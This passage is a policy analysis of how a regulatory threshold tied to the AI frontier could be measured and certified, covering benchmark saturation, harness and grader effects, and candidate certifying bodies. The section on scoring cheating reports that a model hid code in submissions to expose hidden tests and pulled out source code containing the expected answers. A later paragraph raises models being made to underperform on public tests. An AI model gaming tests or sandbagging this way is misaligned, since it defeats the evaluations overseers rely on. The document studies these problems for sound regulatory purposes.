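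OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96% on GPQA-diamond, or about eight wrong answers. If Astra is one of the three most capable models, that score alone keeps the test in use under the study's rule. But Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA-diamond from its Intelligence Index on 4 September because it considered the test saturated.

The study partly addresses this. It warns that some GPQA-diamond questions may be unanswerable or have wrong official answers, and it lets the regulator lower a test's ceiling to allow for such errors. If six of the 198 official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%, and Astra would be about a point below the real ceiling. Astra's score doesn't show whether the eight questions it missed are faulty or just hard. Experts would have to check them, which can take more than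 half an hour per question. That is manageable for eight questions, and the experts could start with those on which rival models agree on the same "wrong" answer. A model that saw the official answers in training might also repeat the wrong ones and so score above the real ceiling.

Even with perfect answer keys, one percentage point is a finer distinction than this test can make. The standard error of a 96% score on 198 questions is

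√(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 198) ≈ 1.4 points

Assuming the two models' errors are independent, a rival would have to score about 91% or lower for the gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Comparing the models question by question would detect somewhat smaller gaps, but GPQA-diamond probably stopped separating the leading models well before any of them could reach 99%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models. The paper compares the spread of the top models' scores with the measurement uncertainty. In slides on the study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) reports that 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks show high or very high saturation.

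The slides distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores cluster well below the ceiling. Their example of stagnation is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which models were stuck until a new generation did much better. A regulator that retired tests whenever the leaders' scores were close together would have retired this one too early. It would be safer to retire a test only when the leaders' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score anyone could honestly get.

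### How long benchmarks last

The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes with its methodology gives a rough measure of how long a test stays useful. Since August 2025, Artificial Analysis has added nine tests to its index and then removed them.

| Test | What it covers | Joined | Left | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a computer's command line | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
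| τ³-Banking | Customer service | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Tasks at a computer's command line | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | January 2026 | October 2026 | 9 |
| CritPt, full set | Physics research problems | January 2026 | October 2026 | 9 |
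| IFBench | Following instructions | August 2025 | June 2026 | 10 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | August 2025 | October 2026 | 14 |

The median lifetime is nine months. Some tests were removed because repaired or more realistic versions replaced them, rather than because of saturation. The table leaves out tests that are still in use, so it makes lifetimes look somewhat shorter than they are.

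The four tests in the JRC formula have had similar problems. Artificial Analysis dropped a 500-problem subset of MATH in August 2025, two months before the study was published. It dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026 and GPQA-diamond in September 2026. Hobbhahn and his co-authors thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025.

Some tests have gone from almost entirely unsolved to almost entirely solved within a single regulatory cycle. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best model solved about 5% of the set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

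The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only part of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model that solves 97.6% of sound problems would still have scored about 57% on the old set. But a regulator that had set a threshold on the old edition would have had to retest every model near it.

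Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper. On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

The study's six-month updates would replace saturated benchmarks as well as adjust the threshold. That interval would work for a test that lasts nine months, because the regulator would usually notice at a review that the test was becoming less useful. It is too slow for ARC-AGI-3, because if a regulator adopted the test in April and next reviewed it in October, nearly all of the test's useful life would have passed in between.

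Artificial Analysis has faced the same choice. It says it held back changes to keep its index stable during major model releases, and it went eight months without a full new version. It then changed the list of tests three times between 4 September and 27 October. A regulator could update its tests at least every six months, retire a test sooner if it no longer separates the leading models, and keep some harder tests in reserve, having already run the current models on them.

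### The same model in two harnesses

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model playing the same games under two different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model must write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

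| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored higher using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter runs cost less than the Standard runs at every effort level. Whether the test is saturated also depends on the harness. All six adapter scores are within about three points of the ceiling, while the Standard scores are well below it.

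OpenAI had found a similar effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing conversations. Press coverage of Astra then widely repeated a comparison of its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also published the comparison, explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the first was an adapter score and the second a Standard one.

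A regulator could make the same mistake, with worse consequences. Suppose a rule covers every model within 40 points of the leader on ARC-AGI-3. In July, before it began reporting both harnesses, the foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%. If officials use Astra's Standard score as the reference, the threshold is 22.7% and the rule covers Opus 5. Using the 99.9% score raises the threshold to 59.9%, which exempts Opus 5.

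ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms. But customers buy Astra with the features that the adapter uses, so the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do for them. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

The JRC study leans towards a common setup. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, it suggests a harness with three tools, for running commands, running Python code and editing files. It doesn't require the best possible setup, because the regulator needs only the differences between models. This assumes that a plain harness holds every model back by about the same amount. The ARC-AGI-3 results make that doubtful, because they show a harness effect of 37 points on one model, though they don't show two models changing places. A regulator could check by running the few models near the line in both setups.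 If a model is above the line in one and below it in the other, the rule has to specify which result counts.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some tasks it concealed code in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

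| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

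The choice decides whether Sol sets the reference point. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would lead by a wide margin. A rule covering models within a factor of ten of the longest horizon would then set the threshold at 27 hours and exempt Opus 4.6.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring useful work but suits a regulator less well. Finding a hole in a test environment is an ability that matters for cybersecurity. Counting it as failure also makes a model prone to cheating look weaker than it is, so the model may fall below a legal threshold. A regulator could publish the result with cheating counted as failure and as success, and test the model further if the two results fall on different sides of the threshold.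 METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions have to be the same for every model.

### Faulty questions and changing graders

SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark in the JRC study's basket, checks each repair with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

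That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the faulty tests rejected every correct repair, a model that solved all 500 problems would score about 84%. Scores could then never come within a point of 100%, so the JRC rule would keep the benchmark in use indefinitely unless the regulator lowered the ceiling. A score well above 84% would suggest that a model had memorised the expected repairs or happened to match them. The real ceiling is less definite, because a flawed test can reject one correct solution and accept another.

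OpenAI looked for errors where models failed most, so its 59.4% can't be applied to the rest of the problems. But the result is a warning about keeping only the hardest questions, a common way to extend a benchmark's life. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of those they still get wrong. Artificial Analysis kept 40 of the 70 problems in the new version of its physics test, CritPt, for the October index. In November it regraded every model after the test's creators made the grading more robust.

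A score can also depend on the grader, and language models now grade many open-ended answers. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three of its tests with one newer model, and updated the banking test at the same time. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Earlier in the year it had to change one grader because the previous model was no longer available. A legal standard that uses a commercial model as its grader therefore depends on the company keeping that model available.

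### What rescaling does to a threshold

When Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index, the whole scale shifts. According to VentureBeat, a January 2026 revision lowered the top models' scores from 73 to 50 or below, deliberately, to leave room for progress. Scores fell again with the version released in September. Claude Opus 5, which led the index with 63 points in early August, scored 51 on the new version, and GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 61 on an earlier version, scored 53.

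A rule with a fixed threshold of 55 points would have covered Opus 5 in August and no model after the September change, even though no model became weaker.

Tying the threshold to the leader doesn't fully solve this, because the gaps between models change as well. Artificial Analysis put Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol in its 4 September version and six points above in the next version, a few days later. If the threshold had been five points below Astra's score, Sol would have gone from covered to exempt without any change to either model. The margin would have to be reset with every version, which gives whoever chooses the tests a good deal of influence over which companies the law covers.

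### Replacing tests and linking the scales

New tests separate the leading models again. Astra solves 59% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which entered the index in September, and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 52%. But good replacements are hard to find quickly enough. After Astra's results, ARC Prize was still exploring what the next generation of its benchmark should test.

Harder tests also tend to cost more. Each of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, far above the JRC study's guideline of about $1,000. Subsets like the study's shortened SWE-bench Verified are cheaper but give less precise scores. A score of 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven percentage points, compared with about two on all 500. A government regulating companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training could reasonably pay for the full test.

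Replacing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress, because scores on the new test can't be compared with scores on the old one. Running some of the same models on both tests solves this, which is how the Epoch Capabilities Index puts different tests on one scale. Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof" for this reason.

That claim holds only while some of the tests are still hard for the leading models. On the S-shaped curve behind the index, with the slope set to 1, a rise in score from 50% to 51% means a capability gain of 0.04, while a rise from 96% to 97% means a gain of 0.30. So near the ceiling, one or two mislabelled questions could look like a substantial difference in capability. The fitting method limits this error by giving such results little weight, but the estimate then depends on the few hard tests that remain. If every test is near its ceiling, linking them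 adds no information about the leading models.

Linking also requires models that testers can still run. When a developer withdraws an old model, nobody outside the company can run it on a new benchmark. A regulator would have to test the reference models on the new benchmark before the old one became saturated, or require developers to keep a few old models available for testing.

Linking tests is still a better basis for a rule than only replacing them, because the threshold can stay on one scale while the tests change. Converting scores to that scale adds error, which the regulator should publish. It should not treat a model whose score is within that error of the threshold as clearly above or below it.

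### Private tests and scores without a ceiling

Artificial Analysis has also moved towards tests with private questions or answers, which made up 20% of its index in August 2026, 40% on 4 September and 45% a few days later. Private questions make it harder for a developer to train on the test, which the audit suggests had happened with SWE-bench Verified. But they don't stop models from getting better, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, an analysis of 60 benchmarks, found that private test sets have only a limited effect on saturation.

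Private tests also conflict with self-assessment. The JRC study recommends public benchmarks if developers have to test their own models, because a company can't otherwise tell whether the rule covers it. A regulator could use a public test for developers and a hidden one of matching difficulty for checks. A large gap between a model's two scores would suggest that the model had been trained on the public questions, or that its developer had made it underperform on them.

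METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, because a task can always be longer, but the task suite limits what it can reliably measure. The tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond anything METR tested. METR puts that figure well outside the range in which it trusts its task suite. This limit is less visible than a score of 100%, and raising it means writing and checking tasks that take people weeks.

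Testers can also use Elo ratings, which they calculate from wins and losses, as Chatbot Arena does. These ratings have no upper limit, but each is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings, so testers need a fixed anchor. For its test of professional work, Artificial Analysis set human experts at 1,000 in June 2026, re-anchored the scale to a DeepSeek model at 1,600 in September, and dropped the test from the index in October.

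Including ratings in an index can also cap them. Artificial Analysis converts ratings on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week office projects, by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to a fixed range. This formula appears to give a model rated 2,500 the maximum score, so a model rated 3,000 would score no higher. Artificial Analysis says it may adjust the range as models improve, which would mean rescaling the scores again.

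Efficiency, a third measure, can distinguish between models that all complete a test. ARC Prize counts how many actions a model needs to solve each game. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But a regulator would have to decide whether solving the same problem in fewer steps makes a model more dangerous or just cheaper to run.

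## Which body could certify the reference point

Certifying the reference point means declaring, with legal effect, where the frontier stood on a particular date. Whatever measure a law adopts, someone has to choose the tests or estimates, apply them on that date and defend the result against companies it disadvantages. No body certifies a reference point today, though several measure the frontier for other purposes.

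### What certification requires

A certifier needs access to unreleased models and confidential figures. Without it, the certifier would have to estimate training compute from outside, with an error of threefold or more, and could test a model like Fable 5 only with its safeguards on, which block some of the test questions. It needs technical staff who can run agent tests, notice when a model cheats and tell a faulty question from a hard one. It also needs money for testing, since running twenty models on ARC-AGI-3 alone could cost $1 million at up to $50,000 a run.

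The certifier has to be independent of developers, because companies near the threshold can gain from moving it. It also has to be independent of politicians, who may want to spare a domestic company or burden a foreign one. It should publish its methods so that companies can predict roughly where they will fall and outsiders can repeat the calculation, even if the test questions stay secret. It should announce measurement dates in advance, because the timing can affect which company leads. Companies should be able to appeal, within a deadline, to someone other than the certifier, while the published threshold stays in force.

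Few bodies can meet all these conditions. A private organisation can publish what it likes, but it sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the developer can later withdraw that agreement. A government can legally require developers to give an agency access, but ministers can then pressure that agency.

### Measured distances to the frontier

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has come closest to publishing an official reference point. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) fitted a capability scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Its method is related to but simpler than the one behind Epoch AI's index, and treats the chance of solving a task as depending only on the gap between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning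 and mathematics.

On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

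DeepSeek's own results gave a gap of about two months. CAISI traced the difference to the choice of tests. On GPQA-diamond, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's developers may have trained towards the public tests, or those tests may be too easy to separate strong models, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. CAISI did take the useful precautions of fixing its list of tests before seeing any results and reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

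Other bodies have found different gaps in 2026.

| Who measured | Models | What they measured | Distance behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including private tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI interprets its results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks the developer chose | About 2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two leading Chinese open-weight models | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
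| Epoch AI | Open models | General capability | About 4 months |

These rows compare different models on different abilities, so some of the spread is real. But CAISI and Epoch also disagree about the same model. Epoch's index puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 155.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, a difference of about four and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. GPT-5 came out eight months before DeepSeek V4, so Epoch's scale implies that DeepSeek V4 is about four months behind the frontier, half of CAISI's figure. A rule covering every model within six months of the leader would cover DeepSeek V4 if Epoch certified the frontier and exempt it if CAISI did.

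CAISI may be right, since private tests are harder to train for. But it is an American agency, and its parent institute, NIST, says its job includes helping to secure and advance American leadership in AI. Nothing suggests that CAISI bent its figures, and choosing the tests beforehand makes that harder. Still, a Chinese developer could object that CAISI has a conflict of interest if it sets the reference point alone.

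The British and American institutes have also worked together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released in July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved turning known weaknesses in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

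On Epoch's general index, by contrast, Kimi K3 was the best model from any developer except Anthropic and OpenAI, about five points behind the leader. A certifier that measured only cyber ability would put it much further back. The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't do without the developers' help. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, so its overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

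### CAISI's position after June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a dispute inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees. In a letter to the administration on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the published comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026).

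The pause was partial, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared on the institute's website on 23 July. But Khanna (2026), writing as the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had directed CAISI in its own AI plan to study those subjects and publish evaluations as appropriate.

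CAISI also lost two leaders within months. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people in the article fear political interference, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

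The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows an order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISSI still publishes guidance and methods. In October it issued advice with the NSA and CISA on handling AI agents that break their operators' rules. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps its users. But CAISSI seems to have stopped publishing its regular comparisons of models, which an indexed trigger would need.

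The centre also has limited funding and legal authority. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a temporary loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. Transformer also notes that the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another draft would have authorised $100 million.

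### The other candidates

The NSA has the strongest security, but its benchmark is classified, and the June order in the Federal Register has agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Outsiders have had to go to court for more. After Protect Democracy sued for records on the framework, the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the release as revealing the framework "very partly". Companies must be able to contest the certified figure, so an agency that can't explain its figure in public is a poor choice to certify it.

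The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' consent and has no regulatory powers. It is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. These ties give it influence within the UK government but make it harder to present as a neutral evaluator of American or Chinese companies.

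The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only candidate that already has legal powers over the companies. A draft regulation would give the Commission detailed procedures for obtaining models, source code and weights, as LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* explains. It would also set rules for the independence of outside experts and let developers respond to preliminary findings. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. The scientific panel provides outside advice, but the Commission is a political body and has published no method for identifying the most advanced models.

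In November 2024, ten governments (counting the EU as one) formed an international network of AI institutes, which has run joint tests to see how closely its members' methods agree. The network cannot require developers to provide a model, and no court can review its decisions, so it could agree on a method but would need its members to apply it.

| Body | Access to unreleased models | Who pays | Who could put pressure on it | What it publishes | Appeal |
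|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | By agreement | US Congress | The White House, the Commerce Department | Guidance, and until mid-2026 comparisons of models | None |
| NSA | By agreement | US Congress | The president | Almost nothing about its AI test | None in the order |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | UK government | Ministers | Many test results | None |
| European AI Office | Legal powers, with a possible gap for internal models | EU budget | The Commission, member governments | Rules and guidelines, but no measured frontier | EU courts |
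| Epoch AI, METR, Artificial Analysis | When developers allow it | Donors, commissions or customers | Funders and developers | Scores and methods | Informal corrections |

None of these bodies publishes the position of the frontier on a fixed date each year. Epoch and Artificial Analysis come closest, because they update their indices whenever they have new results, and a regulator could adopt the values as they stand on a chosen day.

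### Who pays the private measurers

FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known test, shows how developers' money can complicate measurement. OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics problems that became the core of the test. It owns these problems and has access to them and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch holds back for independent testing. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced a record score, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch later said it should have been more open.

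Epoch has still published results unfavorable to its funder. OpenAI had claimed a score above 25% for its o3 model, but the version released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computation, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's claim was false. A certifier has to be willing to make this kind of check. Epoch's capability index also rests partly on research that Google DeepMind funded.

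METR relies mainly on donations and says it has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free access to models and computing credits. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and custom benchmarking to businesses, including some in the AI industry. Neither arrangement is improper, but a donor can stop giving, a customer can leave, and a developer can refuse access to its next model. AP notes that AI developers can limit the access of independent evaluators in general and do without their evaluations.

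Government bodies use private contractors too. Scale AI worked with CAISSI to build DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that models have not seen before, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A certifier that used DualChem to compare Meta's models with its rivals' would need to show that nobody at Meta had seen the questions.

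### Regulators that already fix a moving reference

Regulators in other fields have set limits relative to the best performers for decades. Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollutants industry by industry. Where an industry has at least 30 existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12% achieve. In smaller industries, the EPA uses the average of the best five. These averages include only plants for which the agency has emissions information, so missing data move the reference point, much as an undisclosed training run would for frontier AI.

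Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets efficiency targets for products such as air conditioners, refrigerators and cars. Officials start from the most efficient product on the market and can add an allowance for expected progress. They can also exclude products that use special technology, which is a formal way of handling the outlier problem that compute indices face. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it sells, so it can still sell some that fall short of it.

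The annual list of globally systemic banks is the nearest match to an indexed trigger. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes it using a method from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. For each of several indicators, such as size and cross-border business, the method divides a bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A bank that accounted for 1.3% of every total would score 130 basis points, the threshold for the list. If its competitors grew and it didn't, its score would fall. The about 30 banks on the list have to hold extra capital.

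| Scheme | Who supplies the data | How officials date the snapshot | How they settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act floor | Plant operators, whom the EPA can order to test and report | It uses the data on record when the EPA sets the standard, and the EPA reviews the standard every eight years | Public comment, then a federal appeals court |
| Top Runner | Manufacturers, using standard test methods | It uses the best product when officials set the target, which usually applies three to ten years later | Discussion in an advisory committee that includes industry, then public comment |
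| Systemic banks | Banks, through their national supervisors | It uses financial year-end figures for a list published the following November, with capital rules from January over a year later | Supervisors' review before publication, then national regulators and courts |

All three depend on figures from the companies they regulate, so self-reporting doesn't by itself rule out a credible reference point. The companies report under common definitions to an authority that can check the figures. An AI certifier would be in a similar position if developers reported their training compute to it under one accounting rule and faced penalties for false reports.

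The delays in these schemes would work much less well for frontier AI. The November 2024 bank list used figures from the end of 2023 and set capital requirements from January 2026. If the largest training run grows four- or fivefold a year, a two-year-old compute reference point would be 16 to 25 times too low. The Clean Air Act is slower still, because a federal court has held that the EPA doesn't have to recalculate the 12% floor at its eight-year reviews.

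Companies can also time their activity around a fixed measurement date. Banks can shrink some activities before the year ends and expand them afterwards, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year to discourage this. An AI developer could delay a release until the day after the measurement. If that model would have been the new leader, the line would stay lower for another year and its weaker rivals would remain covered. Averaging over a year would work badly for a measure that quadruples in that time. A certifier could instead record the leading model in each of the three months before its deadline and use the highest value, so that a company would have to hold its model back for a whole quarter to affect the line.

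In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's standards for brick kilns, in part because the agency's floors did not reflect what the best performers had achieved. A court could review an AI reference point in the same way if the law defined the calculation precisely enough. Judges could check a definition based on "the best-performing 12%" much more closely than one based on "the most advanced models".

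### What happened with LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark interest rate that determined payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The administrator, a trade association of banks, discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

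A false submission could still move the average, even though the calculation discarded the highest and lowest figures. Suppose eight banks submit rates from 2.50% to 2.57% in steps of 0.01. The middle four average 2.535%. If the bank at 2.52% submits 2.60% instead, the calculation discards its figure, but the 2.56% submission moves into the middle four and the average rises to 2.545%. That increase is worth $100,000 a year on a $1 billion contract, and a bank could have many such contracts.

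Some traders asked their banks' submitters for rates that suited their positions, and traders at different banks also cooperated. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low rates to avoid looking weak. Barclays paid about £290 million to British and American authorities in 2012, and other banks paid more. Britain's financial regulator then began supervising LIBOR, and a new private administrator replaced the trade association. In the United States, a public body, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, began publishing a replacement rate based on actual transactions. The last regular LIBOR panel ended in June 2023.

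AI developers have similar conflicts. A company near the line has a reason to underreport its compute, and every company below the leader benefits if the leader reports more, because that raises the line. LIBOR was vulnerable because banks submitted estimates that were hard to prove false. A compute figure backed by job logs and cloud invoices is more like a transaction record, and a benchmark score that the certifier can reproduce is better still. LIBOR averaged submissions from a panel of banks, whereas a line indexed to the largest training run may depend on one company's figure.

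### A single public certifier

The best argument for one public body is that it can compel access and issue a decision that binds everyone until a court changes it, as the EPA does. Companies would have one number to plan around and one place to contest it, instead of having to reconcile a four-month lag from one institute with an eight-month lag from another. With perhaps five leading developers to assess, the workload is manageable. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that at this scale government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

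Khan also identifies a risk in a public certifier. Her paper examines OpenAI's proposal for a stronger CAISI, which would develop its methods together with the companies it measures. She warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She would require public consultation and reasons for each change, as American administrative law does for binding rules.

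Consultation does little to protect a certifying body from political pressure. CAISI lost two leaders and, reportedly, its freedom to publish, without any change in the law. A statute could give the body's head a fixed term, require publication on a set date and provide a budget for several years. These protections would make interference slower and more visible, though a determined government could still cut the staff or ignore the duty to publish.

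### Several bodies whose results a rule combines

A rule could instead take the median of several published measurements. Suppose three bodies put the leading model at 160, 162 and 171 on a shared scale, giving a median of 162. If a government forced the third body to report 140, the median would fall only to 160, while the average would drop from 164.3 to 154, enough to bring a large number of models into the rule. If the third body stopped publishing, the rule could use the other two measurements until it resumed.

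Using several bodies protects against one that is captured or mistaken, but not against errors they share. Two institutes that use the same saturated benchmark, or accept the same false compute figure, will agree and both be wrong. The bodies would also have to measure the same thing. The British figure of 4–7 months is for cyber and Epoch's figure of 4 months is for general ability, so a median of the two would mean very little. The bodies would first have to agree on a common set of models, a harness and a way of linking their scales. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that the British and American institutes can do this for one model in one field.

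NIST has published a statistical method, illustrated with 22 models on three benchmarks, that could help combine estimates from several bodies. It often measures the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques, so a rule could give less weight to a body whose estimate is very uncertain. However, the combined figure would have to wait for the slowest body, and a company unhappy with it might have to challenge several institutions in different countries.

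### Private measurement under public audit

Private organisations already have working indices, and a government would need years to match their record. They also publish more of their methods than the NSA does. A regulator could contract with one of them and adopt its index on a fixed day. The regulator would audit the organisation's accounts and conflicts of interest, and rerun a sample of the tests. Britain's reform of LIBOR, which put a private administrator under a public regulator, is a precedent. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a related arrangement, in which an independent body would accredit and fund AI evaluators generally so that they need not depend on the companies they assess.

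The regulator would still have to make the final decision itself. American courts accept that an agency may use private expertise, but expect it to keep control of the outcome. A company that wanted to appeal would therefore challenge the agency's decision to adopt the figure. The agency could then obtain confidential data and pass only a checked total to the private measurer, or correct the published figure and give its reasons.

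In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who says he established CAISI, calls for public, standardised testing tools whose results people can interpret. A private index could meet that standard, but its owner may have commercial reasons to change it. Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index, which makes sense for its readers. Under a legal contract, it would have to keep running the certified edition alongside the new one until the regulator approved the change. The contract would also have to cover what happens to the data and private questions if the measurer closes or a developer buys it.
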